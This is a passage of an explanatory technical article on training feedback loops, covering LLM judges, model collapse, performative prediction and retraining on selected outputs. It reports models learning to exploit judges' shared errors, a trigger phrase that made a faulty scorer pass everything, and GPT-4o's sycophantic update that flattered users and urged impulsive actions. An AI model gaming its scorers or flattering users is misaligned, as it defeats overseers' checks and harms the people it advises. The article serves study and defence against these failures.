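Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes, as the earlier results on panels showed. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, requiring four judges with unrelated blind spots to agree cut the final error rate from 25% to 14%. But training against a panel can teach a model to exploit the errors that its judges share. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict of the three-family panel as the training score, the proportion of wrong answers that the panel passed rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge that was not used in the training also passed wrong answers more often.

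Changing how a judge works can matter more than adding another judge. Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject the submitted one if unsure. When Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. A version used as a training score, which solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This method needs a final answer that a program can compare and a judge that can solve the problem. In the programming test, it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse.

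An easy precaution in revision loops is to give the judge a separate context, so that it scores each draft without seeing the conversation that produced it. The second copy of GPT-3.5 in Pan and colleagues' experiment worked this way. But this removes only errors that come from the shared conversation. Zhou's judges saw only the question and the answer, and training still produced answers that fooled them. For agents, separation also means keeping the expected answers and old result files where the agent can't read them.

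Engineers can also train the judge to resist known tricks, but new ones may remain. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained on phrases that had fooled it. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that the original judge had caused, but a new search still found phrases that got 9% to 31% of wrong answers past the retrained judges.

### Checking fresh outputs and stopping early

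The most direct protection is to have people or a trusted test check a random sample of the model's current outputs. Old samples are not enough because the scoring errors change as the model changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

The sample of checked answers has to be large enough to show a gradual decline. In the example with persuasive errors, accuracy falls from 97.2% in round 3 to 93.9% in round 10. That fall is about the size of the typical error in the comparison with 100 checked answers per round, and two and a half times the typical error with 500.

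Random checks are less effective as training data. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, checking 40% of items and training on the corrections lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most of the checks fell on items that the judge already scored correctly. They suggest checking the items the judge is least certain about. That would miss any persuasive errors that the judge accepts with confidence, so some checks should still be drawn at random from the answers that passed.

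Using a trusted scorer for some of the updates can also prevent training from stalling or collapsing. When Egashira and colleagues used one every ten steps, the runs that would otherwise have levelled off kept improving. The runs with the "python" trigger still collapsed unless the trusted scorer was used every second step. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger in nearly every answer. The faulty scorer then passed everything, so the models learned only from the trusted one.

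A trusted scorer that is too expensive to use for training can still show when to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a procedure that scores the model every 20 steps on separate test prompts, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount would not cause this difference in trend, because all its scores would be raised equally. The engineer can go back to the version that the stronger judge scored highest and have people check it on new tasks, because the stronger judge can be fooled too.

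## Retraining successive models on selected outputs

A scoring error can outlast the model it affected if that model's outputs help train the next one. Each round of this loop is one generation of models. Users, judges or engineers select some of the current model's outputs, and a company trains the next model partly on them.

### How "goblin" spread from one model to the next

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of this kind. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look alarming at the time, but GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one.

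An optional personality called "Nerdy", which was instructed to use playful language, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. One training reward was meant to encourage this personality. When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks, the reward scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

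The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. According to OpenAI, the model produced the rewarded words more often, and some of its outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate sample answers), which strengthened the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

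OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5 by the time it found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress such mentions.

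The reward was biased toward creature words, and outputs were fed back as training examples after a delay of at least one model generation. OpenAI's account does not show how much of the spread came from reusing outputs and how much came from reinforcement learning within a single model. Training two otherwise identical successors, one with the reused outputs and one without, would separate the two effects.

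### A habit's rate across generations

Let r be the share of a model's outputs that contain some habit, such as a creature metaphor. A share α of the next model's training examples comes from outside the loop, for example from human writers, and contains the habit at a rate r₀. The rest are selected outputs of the current model. If selection and training multiply the habit's rate by g, the *amplification*, then

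r<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − α)·g·r<sub>t</sub> + α·r₀

The habit's rate settles only if the multiplier (1 − α)·g is below 1, and it then approaches α·r₀/(1 − (1 − α)·g). With g = 1.5 and α = 0.2, the multiplier is 1.2 and the rate keeps growing. With α = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.75 and the rate settles at twice r₀.

A moderate preference is enough to produce an amplification of 1.5. Suppose users choose between two outputs and pick the one with the habit 75% of the time. If the habit is rare, it will be 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 times as common among the chosen outputs as among all outputs. With four outputs and the same strength of preference, users pick the one with the habit half the time, so g is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

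An engineer can learn little from the first few generations about whether a habit will settle. If r₀ and the starting rate are both 1%, the habit reaches 2.5% after three generations with α = 0.2 and 1.6% with α = 0.5, and is still rising in both cases. It is better to measure g directly by comparing the habit's rate in the selected examples with its rate in all the outputs they came from. Training can amplify a habit further, so the engineer should also compare the new model's rate with the rate in its training data.

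The rate cannot keep growing by the same factor because it cannot exceed 100%. As the habit spreads, users more often see two outputs that both have it, and their preference then makes no difference. When users choose between two outputs, the rate among the chosen ones is therefore 1.5r − 0.5r² instead of 1.5r. The table shows the rate the habit reaches if r₀ is 1%.

| Outside share α | Multiplier (1 − α)·g | End point if g stayed at 1.5 | End point with saturation |
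|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | None | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | None | 51% |
| 1/3 | 1 | None | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

With saturation, the loop settles at every value of α. Below α = 1/3, however, it can settle at a point where a large share of the model's outputs show a habit that appears in 1% of human writing.

Filtering the selected outputs also helps, because it lowers g. With α = 0.2, removing more than a sixth of the examples that contain the habit brings the multiplier below 1. But engineers can filter only the habits they have noticed, and a careless filter can remove good examples. OpenAI found, for instance, that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Outside data also limits habits that nobody has noticed.

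Delay has a different effect here than in the summary loop. It does not cause overshoot, because old outputs push the rate in the same direction as new ones would. If each model learned from outputs two generations old, the rate would change half as fast, but the condition for settling would be the same. Delay does make repair less effective, because each generation that begins training before the fix adds another round of growth.

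### Retraining on unselected outputs

A model trained only on its predecessor's outputs loses variety by chance, even if nobody selects the outputs (g = 1). A phrase that appears in one output in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000 outputs. If it doesn't appear, a successor trained only on that sample may never produce it. Researchers call this loss *model collapse*, although they use the term for several kinds of failure.

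Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, gave a condition under which mixing in real data prevents this. Let λ be the amount of synthetic data per unit of real data. The loop returns to the best available model after a small disturbance if

λ(1 + Lε/h) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type, h is how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from that model's weights, and L is how much this sharpness varies across the data. The bracket is at least 1, so λ must be below 1/2, which means real data must make up more than two thirds of the total.

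This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that any share of real data above zero is enough if a model can represent the data perfectly. Each generation then multiplies the error by 1 − α, as the simple model predicts for g = 1.

Both proofs assume unlimited samples and a starting model close to the best one. They also require the fit to get worse in every direction away from the best weights. Language models do not meet this requirement, because doubling one set of weights and halving another that multiplies it can leave every output unchanged. Nobody can measure ε, L or h for a large language model, so the theorems explain why real data helps but cannot be used to calculate how much a particular model needs.

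In Bertrand and colleagues' experiments, image models trained only on their own outputs always got worse. One type of model stayed stable on small pictures of animals and vehicles when trained on as much synthetic data as real. On faces, it stayed stable only with less than half as much synthetic data as real.

### Keeping the old data

Those experiments discarded each generation's synthetic data after using it once. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data each generation with adding to it. They worked out the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If E is the first model's error, the error of the nth model is

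- nE if each generation's data replace the last
- E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if the data accumulate

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below 1.65E. By the nth generation, the newest batch makes up 1/n of the data, so its random error has 1/n of the effect, or 1/n² when squared. Robbins and Monro's shrinking corrections limit scoring noise in the same way.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the data raised the error on unseen stories, and accumulating it did not. Replacing the data with a growing amount of purely synthetic text still did harm, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered as well as having more data. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those "real" stories.)

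Accumulation protects much less against selection, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues left for future work. Suppose every generation adds an equal batch of selected outputs in which a habit is 1.5 times as common as in the model's ordinary outputs. The second model then has the habit at 1.25 times its original rate, the tenth at 2.5 times and the hundredth at 7.6 times. If each batch instead replaced the earlier data, with no outside data added, the tenth model would have the habit at 38 times the original rate, unless saturation slowed the growth. Accumulation therefore reduces the growth from exponential to roughly the square root of the number of generations, but the habit still spreads because selection favors it every time, so the errors do not average out.

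Outputs can also lose variety while their average error stays low. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, had language models generate logical expressions, whose correctness a program can check. Over repeated retraining, the outputs stayed correct but became less diverse. Fresh data slowed this loss of diversity but did not stop it.

### Retraining on outputs that people choose

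Ferbach and colleagues mainly study selection. In their setup, a user sees m outputs and picks one, as when an image generator offers four pictures. The chance of picking output x is proportional to e<sup>R(x)</sup>, where R(x) is the reward the user gets from it. The next model learns from the chosen outputs.

If the loop uses no outside data, the average of e<sup>R</sup> rises every generation until it reaches the highest value that the first model could produce. Each rise is at least proportional to the variance of e<sup>R</sup>, which shrinks to zero. The loop ends with only the highest-reward outputs, in the same relative proportions as in the first model. Selection therefore raises reward by reducing variety, and it removes lower-reward outputs whether they are mistakes or variety worth keeping.

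With outside data, Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of that data if λ is below 1/(m − 1), which is the same as requiring α to be above (m − 1)/m. The simple model explains this limit. An output that always wins is m times as common among the chosen outputs as among all outputs, so the largest possible amplification is g = m. The habit equation then gives the most that any output's share can grow relative to the outside data:

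α/(1 − (1 − α)·m)

With four outputs to choose from, 80% outside data limits the increase to a factor of 4, and 90% limits it to 1.5. At 75% or less, the theorem gives no limit. In practice, the preferred kind of output is rarely selected every time, so much less outside data is often enough. With g = 1.5, any share above a third is enough.

In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) allowed for users who disagree or choose inconsistently. They proved that the loop converges to the same end point from any start when α is above (m − 1)/m. For finite m, the loop's behavior at smaller shares is an open question.

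Outside data also makes the loop less sensitive to errors in the reward. With two outputs to choose from and 75% outside data, changing rewards by up to 0.1 moves at most 2.5% of the model's outputs. Without outside data, an arbitrarily small change in rewards can replace all of them, because it can change which outputs have the highest reward.

These theorems assume that rewards never change and that the model learns the chosen outputs perfectly. Zhao and colleagues also treat disagreement as independent noise on each output, as if a different person had rated each one. But a user who likes jokes will favour every joke on the screen. Their result for finite m also requires the noise to be the same for all outputs, which is doubtful when some users love a habit and others dislike it.

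Ferbach and colleagues' experiments show how a reward can favour something outside its definition. They retrained an image model on selected outputs for ten rounds. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model ended up generating almost only aeroplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class at all. The proportions of the ten classes, which should have stayed equal, moved further and further apart because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The creature words probably benefited in the same way from a reward for playfulness. When two thirds of the data was real, the classes stayed roughly equally common, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

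Outside data is a weaker defence against people who choose outputs to mislead the model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not protect image models from such choices.

### When a model changes the data it learns from

A deployed model can also change the outside data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions *performative*. When the bank retrains its model on the resulting defaults, its past predictions shape the next model.

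Suppose the bank predicts a default probability of 0.5 + θ for one group of borrowers and 0.5 − θ for a second group of equal size. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.25θ for the first group and 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.25θ for the second, where the 0.25θ term is the effect of the prediction. Retraining sets the new θ to 0.2 plus 0.25 times the old one. If θ starts at 0, successive retrainings give 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and θ settles at 0.267. The bank's prediction for the first group is then 76.7%, which matches the group's actual default rate.

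The lowest average squared error is 0.170, at θ = 0.4, compared with 0.179 at the point where retraining settles. At θ = 0.4, the bank predicts a 90% default rate for a group in which 80% default. This exaggerated prediction has lower error because it pushes the two groups further apart, which makes their behavior easier to predict. An engineer who minimizes error across the whole loop should check whether the model is reducing error by influencing people.

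Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

In this condition, ε is the *sensitivity*, the most that the data can move when the model's weights move by one unit. β limits how much the gradient changes when the data or the weights change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss that training minimizes. Moving the weights by one unit therefore changes the gradient by at most βε through the shift in the data. This moves the best new weights by at most βε/γ, so the loop is a contraction if βε/γ is below 1.

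The guarantee fails if any of its conditions fails. Suppose the data change abruptly when the prediction θ crosses 0.5, so that the best prediction is 1 if θ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic app could behave like this if every driver avoided whichever road it last reported as busy. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes a case with no stable point. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives the guarantee only under the original conditions.

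Like the proofs about unselected outputs, the theorem requires positive curvature, and a language model's weights do not meet that requirement. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With finite data, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee needs a number of samples per round that grows exponentially with the number of features describing each example, so it is useless for text. The theory is easier to apply to one measured quantity, such as the rate of a habit, because an engineer can estimate how that rate responds to the previous model's rate.

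Retraining can converge to a bad result. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable point is close to the best one if the sensitivity is low. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining still converges when the sensitivity exceeds half of the limit γ/β, but the stable point has the highest error of all.

### When users' preferences change too

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring an earlier version on April 28. OpenAI's training used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback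 and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A thumbs-up comes within seconds of an answer, but this feedback was biased. The effects of bad advice give a more accurate signal, but they may take weeks to appear. OpenAI restored the earlier model within days, which undid the change in weights but did not correct the feedback, so it also said it would change its training techniques. An engineer who withdraws a model should also exclude its conversations and ratings from later training data, because the next model may learn the same behavior from them.

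*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which, each round, users choose among outputs, the model trains on their choices, and the users' preferences move a fraction of the way towards the new model's average output.

Without outside data, any output can permanently become the only one the model produces, with users preferring it because it is all they see. Wei and colleagues proved that this will happen to an output with a large enough head start, but their proof requires a very large one. For features that separate the classes completely, one class must already make up more than 87.5% of the outputs. Their experiment suggests that much less is enough. About 10% of an image model's pictures were aeroplanes at first, and simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes. After 20 rounds, more than 95% of the pictures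 were aeroplanes. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead.

With enough outside data, the loop has one end point, whatever the initial preferences. The theorem requires

(1 − α)·(L<sub>p</sub> + 2L<sub>w</sub>) < 1

where L<sub>p</sub> = 2e<sup>2τ</sup>(2 + e<sup>2τ</sup>), L<sub>w</sub> = 2τe<sup>4τ</sup>, and τ is how strongly preferences affect choices. This is far stricter than it needs to be. If users choose at random (τ = 0), the condition still limits selected outputs to a sixth of the data. At τ = 1, where the best possible output beats the worst 88% of the time, the limit is 0.28%. At τ = 5, the value in the experiments, it is about one example in 11 billion. Yet the loop stayed close to an even mix of classes when 10% of its data was selected outputs. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

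The experiments are also a weak test of changing preferences. Users moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs each round, so two groups that started with different preferences would still have about 82% of that difference after 20 rounds. The model's outputs stayed even mainly because 90% of the training data was real. Wei and colleagues report that faster preference changes also led to lock-in when there was no outside data.

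Their most practical result concerns which outside data to add. They wanted each of four classes that users did not initially favour to make up at least 8% of the outputs. Outside data with equal numbers of every class fell short at α = 0.5, where the four classes ended between 5.9% and 7.7%, but succeeded at α = 0.8. A mixture designed to protect the four classes succeeded at α = 0.33, at about two thirds of the cost of the equal mixture at α = 0.8. The results come from one run per setting, but they suggest that outside data works best when it supplies what selection would otherwise remove.

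Users can also change the loop by leaving. A group that a model serves badly asks it fewer questions and so contributes less data to the next version. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated this feedback on three tasks. The loop increased preference bias, which usually means favouring one kind of content, but reduced disparate bias, which usually means serving some groups worse than others. Measuring only one of these could have made the loop look simply harmful or simply beneficial. To reduce the bias, they used a reward to select generated examples for training. They relied on simulation because researchers cannot get preference data from real products, so the actual strength of these effects is still unknown.
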